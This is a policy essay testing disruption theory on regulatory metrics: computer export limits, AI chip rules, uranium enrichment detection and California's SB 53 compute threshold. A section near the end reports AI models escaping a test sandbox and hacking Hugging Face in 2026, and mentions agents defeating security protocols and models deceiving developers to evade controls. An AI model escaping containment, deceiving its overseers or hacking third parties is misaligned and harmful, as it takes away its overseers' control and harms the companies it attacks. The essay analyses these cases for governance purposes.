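These experiments tested predictions made before the outcomes were known, which most case studies do not. But only about five of the 48 ventures (10%) survived, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the result. Someone who predicted that every venture would fail would have been right about 90% of the time. The 2018 review acknowledges that the sample is small and that survival is a crude stand-in for taking over a market. The rule also depends on Intel's position and how Intel organized each venture, and uses no measurements of how the technologies were improving. The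 rule's success would therefore be evidence for the theory's account of incentives, but not for its account of metrics.

Christensen and his coauthors also made predictions about six industries in a 2004 book, and four turned out as they expected. If each prediction was yes or no, flipping a coin would get at least four right about a third of the time.

Some of Christensen's other forecasts failed, and King and Baatartogtokh collected several. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that drive makers were neglecting 1.8-inch drives just as they had neglected earlier small formats. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had warned about. Marks was right, and by 2015 larger drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch ones. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-rays and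 other radiation imaging, but the older technology improved too quickly. Both forecasts were false alarms, but Christensen made the opposite error with the iPhone, predicting that it wouldn't succeed. According to King, he later decided that it had been disruptive after all, but to personal computers instead of other phones.

The 2018 review treats disruption as relative to a particular firm's business. The internet, for instance, helped catalog retailers do what they already did but undermined shops. This refinement is sensible, and the review credits several like it to researchers who looked for anomalies. But each one also gives forecasters another way to explain a wrong answer afterwards. The refinements would support the theory more strongly if someone had fixed them in advance and then tested them on new cases.

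Tests since 2020 have not done much to settle this. Madhusudan and Panneerselvam (2022), in *Can the Theory of Disruptive Innovation Be Considered Complete?*, examined nine cases in six Indian industries. They found broad support for some of the theory's main concepts, but the theory couldn't explain some outcomes in a developing economy with complicated regulation. They propose a more general definition of disruption, which may be right for India, but nine cases are too few to test a definition drawn from those same cases.

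### Seeing a threat and losing anyway

A firm's failure is weak evidence that it measured a new technology badly, and Kodak is the clearest example. King recounts that Kodak, often cited as a company that overlooked digital photography, worked with Christensen on its response and was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. It still went bankrupt. Better measurements of digital cameras' performance would not have helped, because the cameras had narrow margins and no film to sell afterwards, and Kodak had obligations from its past that a small camera business could not support. Its rival Fujifilm survived mainly by using its knowledge of chemistry to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens.

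Established airlines had a similar problem. They could see what low-cost rivals were doing, but copying them would have required different aircraft, workers, airports and gates. According to research that Christensen and colleagues cite, newspapers saw the internet as a threat and invested in it, but their existing routines kept most of them from using it well. The one that held its lead had set up a separate venture from the start. Gans's *The Other Disruption* (2017) describes how even firms that buy a newcomer or create an independent unit can fail to bring the technology back into the main business, because it changes how the whole product fits together.

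Other cases do look like failures of measurement or judgment. A historian of publishing told King and Baatartogtokh that managers of photo-offset printing firms had doubted that digital printing would ever be fast or good enough, so they misjudged how much it would improve. The big meatpackers dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and they judged it by their own frozen beef, which had failed. Managers of customer-relations software overlooked Salesforce.

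Nobody has counted how common such errors were, even among the 77 cases. The survey covered whether the leaders were improving, whether they overshot, whether they could have responded and whether they floundered. It didn't cover whether they had noticed the threat or what their own figures showed at the time, so a firm that saw the new product clearly would get the same score as one that never looked at it. The 2018 review, published more than 20 years after the theory appeared, lists performance trajectories and innovation metrics among the subjects that researchers had underexplored.

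### Is there a base rate?

A base rate would be the share of successor technologies that the established metric failed to detect in time. None of the published percentages measures this, though several could be mistaken for it.

The 9% from King and Baatartogtokh and the 62% of cases in which leaders floundered both come from a list of examples that Christensen and Raynor compiled to illustrate disruption. The 9% is the share of examples that fit four conditions, none of which is that leaders failed to notice the change. The 62% probably exaggerates how often leaders lose, because the examples were chosen to illustrate the theory. Igami's finding that about half of established drive makers never switched rests on a better sample, because he counted all the major firms across four transitions. But it covers only what firms did, and a firm that stayed with its old drives may have understood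 the new ones perfectly well. Disk drives are also an extreme case. Christensen himself said that no other industry had changed so pervasively and so fast.

Selecting cases by their outcome can also make an industry's usual measure look less reliable than it is. Suppose 100 new technologies score badly on that measure and four of them go on to replace the leading technology. Another six score well from the start and also replace it. The measure has missed four of the ten successors, or 40%. Christensen's definition of disruption leaves out the six that scored well, so a book of disruptions would contain only the four that the measure missed, which would make the measure look useless. The book would also leave out the 96 low scorers that came to nothing, so it wouldn't show that a manager who backed every low scorer would be wrong 96% of the time.

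Gans argued in *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013) that blind spots exist because the great majority of new technologies never disrupt anything. If they all did, established firms would learn to adopt them early. On this view, ignoring technologies that score low is usually the right policy, even though it occasionally misses a disruptive one.

The bias can also hide misses. Some technologies may have failed only because they looked bad on the usual measure and nobody would pay to develop them. A history of successful disruptions would leave them out.

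The record supports the claim that misses happen, even in capable firms, but it doesn't establish how often. The 2011 study by Sood and Tellis comes nearest to a fair sample, and its results suggest that only a minority of successor technologies start out behind. But it tracked how technologies performed and what became of firms, not what anyone's metrics flagged at the time. To calculate a miss rate, a researcher would need a list of new technologies compiled before the outcomes were clear, and the measurements firms were using when each one appeared. *Disk/Trend Report* supplied something close to such a list for one industry, but King and Tucci noted that their data showed what firms did, not what managers thought.

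## Does a theory about firms apply to regulators and safety teams?

Regulators often leave better evidence than disk-drive makers did, because the law requires them to explain their metrics in writing. When an American president raised the limit on computer exports, for example, he had to send Congress a report justifying the new number. Such reports show whether officials saw a change coming, which King and Tucci could not determine for managers at disk-drive makers.

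Disruption theory is about companies that sell products, and its followers have mostly written about companies when discussing AI. Ojomo expects tools such as ChatGPT to start with narrow, assistive tasks and move into firms' core work, but he writes about businesses and jobs, not the agencies that oversee AI. Applying the theory to those agencies is an analogy, and some parts of the analogy hold much better than others.

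### Who plays which part

The established product is the large language model. Training compute and today's capability tests suit it, just as cost per megabyte suited the 8-inch drive. The regulator is more like a reviewer who rates an industry's products on a scale taken from the leading one. Unlike the established firm, it builds no models and loses no sales when a new kind of AI appears.

The neglected market would be people who want a system because it is cheaper, smaller or better at something else, even though it scores badly on the usual measures. Their money would pay to improve it while regulators had no reason to look at it.

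The part of the theory about customers is harder to apply to a regulator, which sells nothing. The nearest equivalent is the companies it regulates, which supply much of its technical information and complain when a limit costs them sales. An agency that relies on them may learn a lot about their next products but little about what others are building. A safety team inside an AI company fits the theory better, because its employer has customers and the team's time goes first to the models the company is about to sell them.

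One part of the theory is stronger for regulators than for firms. In markets, the theory depends on leaders overshooting their customers' needs, which King and Baatartogtokh's experts rarely found. Regulators are concerned with the ability a system needs to do serious harm. For a particular weapon, that level may not rise as better systems appear, the way customers' demands tend to. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, repeats a well-known example: engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a supercomputer about a quarter as powerful as later mass-produced Pentium processors. An AI system could likewise become dangerous while ranking far below the leaders. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders also improve and an attacker may need more ability each year.

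Cannibalization explained much of the established drive makers' delay, and it is the best-measured cause of slow responses in firms. It also doesn't apply to regulators, who have no old product to protect. Regulators can still measure the wrong dimension, forecast badly or follow outdated routines, but the evidence that these problems slow firms comes largely from case studies. The theory again fits safety teams better, because their employer may resist a new test that would delay its own product.

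### How a regulator's position differs

Gans argued that firms are usually right to ignore technologies with low scores. That may be bad advice for a regulator, because missing a dangerous system can do far more harm than reviewing a safe one. Suppose that four of 100 low-scoring AI systems would each cause $1 billion of damage, the amount in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and that a review would prevent it. Reviewing all 100 would be worthwhile if each review cost less than $40 million, even though 96 would find nothing.

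False alarms still take up an agency's attention. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of which were no longer advanced enough to need controlling.

A regulator can also track compute, test scores and number of users together at modest cost, whereas a drive maker had to choose which drive to build. But a regulator may be slow to change a threshold once it is in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold but contains no formula for doing so automatically. A company can change its own safety policy much faster, including to weaken it.

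### Four ways a metric fails

Disruption and Goodhart's law help explain why metrics fail. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

| How the metric fails | What a regulator would see | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold drifts out of date | The measure still ranks systems correctly, but ordinary progress carries too many or too few of them past the number | Neither; this is sustaining innovation |
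| Capability comes from an input nobody counts | A system does more than its score suggests | Disruption, or Henderson and Clark's architectural innovation if familiar parts combine in a new way |
| The measured party games the number | Scores stay on the convenient side of the limit while capability hardly changes | Goodhart's law |
| The danger lies on a dimension nobody tests | Low scores on every existing test | Disruption in Christensen's sense |

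Disruption can make a metric fail even if nobody knows about the metric, whereas Goodhart's law requires someone who knows the measure and responds to it. Seagate's first customers bought small drives because they fitted inside a desktop computer, and would have done so whatever the minicomputer makers were measuring. The two can occur together, since a rule gives people a new reason to adopt an alternative that was already improving.

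### The limit on computer exports

In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of powerful computers using a single measure, "composite theoretical performance". It was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so it was a rate, unlike the totals used in AI laws. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license. By 1994 the threshold was 1,500 MTOPS.

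From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, it started at 7,000 MTOPS. It rose to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The limit grew 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how officials based these numbers on manufacturers' forecasts of what would be on sale within six months. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to that level, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22 of them.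 For the increase to 190,000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification again focused on how available such computers were.

The government dealt with this drift by raising the limit to keep it just ahead of the market. Clustering was a more serious problem. Users were linking ordinary computers with network hardware and software so that the machines worked on one problem together. Each machine was far below the limit and needed no license, but by 1999 clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. GAO shows one such cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research center in India.

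Clustering closely matches the pattern Christensen described. The parts were poor by supercomputer standards but cost much less, and commercial users would have adopted them even without export controls. Clustering was also an architectural innovation, because the computers were familiar and only the way they worked together was new. The government rated each machine separately, a method that dated from when nearly every high-performance computer was a stand-alone machine.

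However, officials had noticed the problem. The president's reports in 2000 discussed clustering but didn't mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. In February of that year, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Five years earlier, a government-commissioned study had concluded that MTOPS was a poor measure for export control. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006.

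The law was one reason for the delay. A 1998 act referred to composite theoretical performance by name and imposed a six-month wait before the president could raise the level at which exporters had to give advance notice of a sale. An increase announced in July 1999 took effect in February 2000, the same day the administration announced the next one. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the act required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

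The lack of a good alternative was another reason. A government advisory committee had examined three other measures, and GAO reported that none would have solved the clustering problem. Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. In 1998, GAO asked for a study of further options. The Commerce and Defense departments looked at a limited number, and GAO later recorded that they planned no further action.

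The 70,000 figure probably overstates what countries gained from clusters. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. GAO's evidence also concerns the computing power countries could assemble, and doesn't establish that anyone used a cluster to design a weapon.

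### What replaced MTOPS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the replacement, which 40 governments had agreed to in December 2005. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap processors performed in large numbers for multimedia, so it overstated some ordinary computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It arguably understated the ability of vector supercomputers, specialized machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The U.S. government considered these machines more important for national security.

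The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by the type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector operations + 0.3 × other operations

Both quantities are in trillions of operations per second, and the limit was 0.75. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion.

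This formula separated specialized machines from ordinary ones, but it did little to stop clustering. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers among the fastest in the world. In effect, the government stopped trying to control computing power that other countries could assemble for themselves and concentrated on special-order machines, whose sale it could still prevent. That may have been the right decision, but it kept the metric usable by giving it a narrower purpose.

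The new limit also needed repeated updates, even though its formula was better. Governments agreed to raise it in December 2009, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded. They agreed to raise it again in 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), and in 2015, according to the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

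The new formula did not improve the government's reasoning about danger either. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the president's report on the formula did not fully address military uses, national security or foreign availability, as the law required. In the 2006 rule, officials also acknowledged a smaller failure. Each time they raised the main limit, they had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS level from 1993 that remained in one section of the regulations.

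### The limit on links between chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both high processing power and high interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Including bandwidth made sense because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. It also addressed one of GAO's complaints about MTOPS, that it ignored how computers were connected.

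Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. These versions were legal, and the government believed they could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. Two of them, the A800 and H800, appeared within months, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). This was an example of Goodhart's law, because Nvidia slowed the connections only to meet the limit.

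The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the correction a year later, on 17 October 2023. The bureau dropped the interconnect bandwidth criterion and kept the original performance limit, a score of 4,800 on a scale based on operations per second. It also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. CSET explains that under the new rule, a data-center chip needs a regular license if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. For example, a data-center chip with a score of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a license even though its score is below 4,800.

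Density is harder to adjust without making a chip worse, because it reflects how advanced the design and manufacturing are. The rule also combines its measures differently now. In 2022 a chip had to exceed both limits to be covered, so it could escape by falling below either one. Since 2023 a high score has been enough on its own. Watching several measures helps a regulator only if a worrying result on one of them is enough to trigger scrutiny, because each measure added to a rule that requires all of them gives a system another way to stay outside it. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI had a similar weakness, because its reporting duty for computing clusters, as Ansari describes it, applied only above both a speed limit and a networking limit.

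The bureau could correct the chip rule in a year because it had the authority to rewrite it, and CSET reports that the administration expected to update the controls annually. Replacing MTOPS took much longer, 11 years from the first official study that criticized it. But the chip rule was also easier to correct, because the bureau could see exactly which chips Nvidia had designed and didn't need to predict what strangers would build from ordinary parts.

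### Uranium and the machines that enrich it

Nuclear safeguards include a measure that lasted and one that did not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its inspections around "significant quantities", which are roughly the amounts of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA has used the same figures since the 1970s, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

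The IAEA's figures for nuclear material have lasted because a bomb needs a minimum mass of material to sustain a chain reaction. A skilled designer can manage with less, and critics have long argued that the figures are too high. But better enrichment technology doesn't change how much uranium a given bomb design needs.

Finding a secret enrichment plant is a different problem, because it depends heavily on the technology the plant uses. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, and most weapons need about 90%. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 44 acres under one roof. In 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*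 (2025). Plants like this are hard to hide from satellites.

The gas centrifuge, which spins the gas in a fast rotor, is much more efficient. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, report that one centrifuge typically multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest by 1.2 to 1.5, whereas a diffusion stage multiplies it by at most 1.004. Going from natural to weapons-grade uranium means multiplying that ratio by about 1,250. The number of stages, n, is roughly:

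centrifuges: 1.2^n = 1,250, so n ≈ 39

diffusion: 1.004^n = 1,250, so n ≈ 1,800

A centrifuge plant therefore needs far less equipment and power. Wood and colleagues put its consumption at about 160 watts per square meter, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. That is similar to a food-service building, and too little for infrared cameras to pick the plant out. Its pipes also leak very little, because most run below atmospheric pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* gives a smaller gap, with centrifuges using perhaps a tenth of the power, but it also describes a secret plant as looking much like any large light-industrial building. In the passage on Oak Ridge, Kemp estimates that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year could fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

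Centrifuges took over much as disruption theory describes. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) recounts that the United States led in centrifuge design but abandoned the immature technology during the war. It later decided that centrifuges were not a viable alternative to its diffusion plants. Five years later, American spies learned of Soviet advances that seemed to make centrifuges a direct competitor to diffusion. By 2008 centrifuges were the main method of enrichment, and only two diffusion plants survived. Commercial operators wanted cheap enrichment, and the loss of a visible heat signature was a side effect.

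Some people inside the established industry saw the danger early. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a secret study written at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, tried to estimate which countries could make a bomb with an open or clandestine centrifuge plant. Yet Wood and colleagues say the weakness in safeguards went largely unnoticed while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges. Iran then worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years. Outsiders exposed the program in 2002, and Iran confirmed in 2003 that it was building two plants.

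Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge, even without foreign help. He concludes that governments should focus on why countries want nuclear weapons instead of trying to control technology. He draws on the histories of about 20 centrifuge programs, which are stronger evidence than a single famous failure. But in MIT News' *3 Questions*, he accepts that one barrier remains, which is that a state must be able to run a research program. Libya and possibly Iraq struggled to do so.

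A less sweeping response is to measure a different step. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for the plants that make the uranium gas, because centrifuges need a supply of it and the conversion process may release detectable particles. His estimates of those releases were coarse, so the method still needed investigation before it could serve as a working detector.

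### Why some measures lasted

The significant quantities have lasted because they measure something every route to a bomb requires. Heat and electricity revealed enrichment plants only while enrichment was inefficient, and the speed of a single machine mattered only while users couldn't easily combine machines. Both were good measures of the method in use at the time. These are only a few cases, and most are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often regulatory metrics fail.

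These cases do suggest that foreseeing a problem is not enough to get policy changed. Government experts understood the problems with clustering and centrifuges years before policy changed. The only quick fix came from an agency that had a clear example of the failure and could rewrite its own rule. The delays resemble Seagate's failure to sell the smaller drive its engineers had already built, although the obstacles for regulators were legal and political rather than commercial.

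Training compute resembles both the nuclear measures that lasted and those that failed. Ansari gives its visibility as a main reason for regulating it, since large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and discusses using infrared imaging to find undeclared data centers. An observer could hope to find a diffusion plant by similar signs. If every dangerous AI system needs a huge training run, compute will be as durable a measure as the mass of uranium. But nobody has established a minimum amount of compute for a dangerous capability, as physics does for the mass of a bomb, and a more efficient method could make the visible signs disappear.

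Even the mass of uranium is useful only because the IAEA's inspectors can check it by measuring the material that countries declare. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check a developer's claim about how much compute it used.

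## Have compute thresholds already missed powerful models?

Outsiders cannot check how much compute a developer used, so the best evidence is a company's own disclosure. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". If he is right, California's 10^26 FLOP threshold misses some of the most capable AI systems of 2026.

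### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its training compute, and that some models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He named no models and gave no totals. The headline says only that most of this year's Claude models were below 10^26, so the strongest ones could still be above it.

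backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the statement to cover Anthropic's frontier models in general. Vladimir Nesov, who tries to estimate the size of training runs, replied that it was consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. He guessed that the models below the line were Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so if his new list is right, his old estimate was at least three times too high.

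SB 53 counts reinforcement learning (RL), so a figure for pretraining alone could have hidden models that were over the legal threshold. backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining. He apparently did not specify the number format, which affects how the total relates to hardware. The law counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast.

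The disclosure doesn't put Anthropic outside SB 53, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above the compute threshold of 10^26. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies separately to each frontier model that a developer deploys, as National Law Review explains. So Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is, though it can choose to.

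This shows that the threshold fell short of its stated purpose, but not that it missed a dangerous model, since a powerful model isn't necessarily dangerous. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the provision requiring a yearly review of the definition "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". By that standard, the threshold missed models in 2026. The European threshold did better. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them fall between the two thresholds and that the EU's rule already covers them.

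He had reasons to present the numbers favorably. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), and he said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals. But he was arguing for a stricter rule that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he admitted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. The claim is probably sound, but it comes from one company and gives only an upper bound.

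### How fast the line loses its meaning

McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will later take:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ g^t

If efficiency triples every year, the requirement falls tenfold, to 10^25, in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3).

The usual source for a rate of about threefold a year is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Nesov's similar guess for Anthropic in 2026 is that new methods make pretraining about three times as efficient.

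Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times. Scher based this on the models from 2023 to 2025 that had used the least compute to reach each level on a combined index of test scores. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 10^26 capability to reach 10^25 |
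|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| Scher, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| Scher, high | 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, which depends mainly on pretraining. Scher's test scores also reflect later training, and his method tracks developers catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. Catching up is easier because a follower knows the goal is achievable and may be able to train on a stronger model's answers. A regulator who wants to know when a smaller developer could reproduce today's most worrying abilities needs the catch-up rate, which is the less certain of the two.

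In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated, about 22,000-fold over eleven years, to particular inventions. They could account for roughly 6,900-fold. Most of that came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so progress for small models had been much slower than the average suggests. This is mildly reassuring about small developers. But a smooth rate of three times a year may average over one very large jump, and a regulator who planned around the average would be unprepared for another.

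The 10^26 figure dates from the executive order of October 2023. If efficiency triples each year, it has risen about 30-fold since then, so performance that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would now need about 3 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. That doesn't mean every model above 3 × 10^24 is dangerous, because the officials who chose 10^26 couldn't have known what a model of that size could do. No known model had reached it in 2023.

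The rate may also be increasing. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Hashim and colleagues describe a November report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development. They also describe similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

backslashN drew a gloomy conclusion for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster able to exploit them was under watch. If dangerous models need less compute than its designers thought, an unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. On his guess, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and matching it with methods three times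 as efficient would still take 10^26. His reply is correct as far as it goes, but a second tripling would bring the requirement down to about 3 × 10^25.

### The hack that the law did not cover

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a specific failure. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of this triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

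People have offered different explanations for why the law didn't apply. McCandlish says regulators relied on the 10^26 line alone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. OpenAI's response suggests a third explanation, that the law does too little about unreleased models. In August, the company asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to frontier models still in training or evaluation.

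The wording of the law fits the state's explanation best. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

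A hack that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage could qualify only through deception. The OpenAI models got past their developer's controls, but that doesn't necessarily count as deception. The state would also have had to find that the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Explanation | Main support | Would changing only this have forced a report? |
|---|---|---|
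| The models were below 10^26 FLOP | McCandlish's statement | Probably not, because the harm was too small |
| The harm was below the law's definition | The state's position and the wording of the law | Yes, if the models were above 10^26 |
| OpenAI had not released the models | OpenAI's request for an amendment | Probably not, because the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on release |

McCandlish's explanation is therefore at most partial. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so he was inferring how much compute OpenAI's models had used, unless the state or OpenAI gave him the figures. OpenAI's models may well have been below the threshold, but laboratories generally keep such figures secret.

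Other duties under SB 53 depend on whether a model has been released. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model, and a model partway through training may not yet have used 10^26 operations. But large frontier developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another schedule.

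Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's rules in September, after the hack. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The review's recommendations include broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let heavy spending on AI research qualify a company as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue, according to the auditing nonprofit AVERI in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Because the proposals address the size of the harm, the timing and the choice of companies together, they don't show which gap mattered in July.

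The definition of harm has the strongest support, and it alone would probably have excluded the hack. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that SB 53 had a gap, but weak evidence against compute thresholds.

### A critic from 2024

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her main pieces of evidence was that small new models kept beating large older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from 2023, with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

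The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its small model on far more text:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

So the newer model used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large saving in under a year. This supports Hooker's point that a fixed threshold goes out of date. But comparing an old model with a new one is weak evidence of whether compute separates strong models from weak ones at any one time.

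Hooker was right that fixed compute thresholds would become outdated. Within three years of the executive order, a leading developer was advancing the frontier with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. She also warned that techniques applied after training would add capability that the thresholds didn't count. The spread of reasoning models has since provided a test of that warning.

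The evidence for her broader skepticism about compute is more mixed. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI development. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times California's threshold, and a company would be unlikely to pay for that if scale had stopped helping. It is too early to tell whether thresholds fail to reduce risk, because SB 53 addresses rare catastrophes and has been in force for less than a year.

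### Whether updating can keep up

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of Hooker's criticism, because they never claimed that one number would last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, treated thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to provide ways to revise the numbers and even replace the metrics. That October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could allow more capable and riskier models to stay below 10^26, and pointed to SB 53's yearly review as the safeguard. Anthropic says it always described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

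This is a good reply if the updates arrive in time, but California's legislature made timely updates harder while drafting SB 53. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the amended bill. The report only makes recommendations, so changing the threshold requires a new law.

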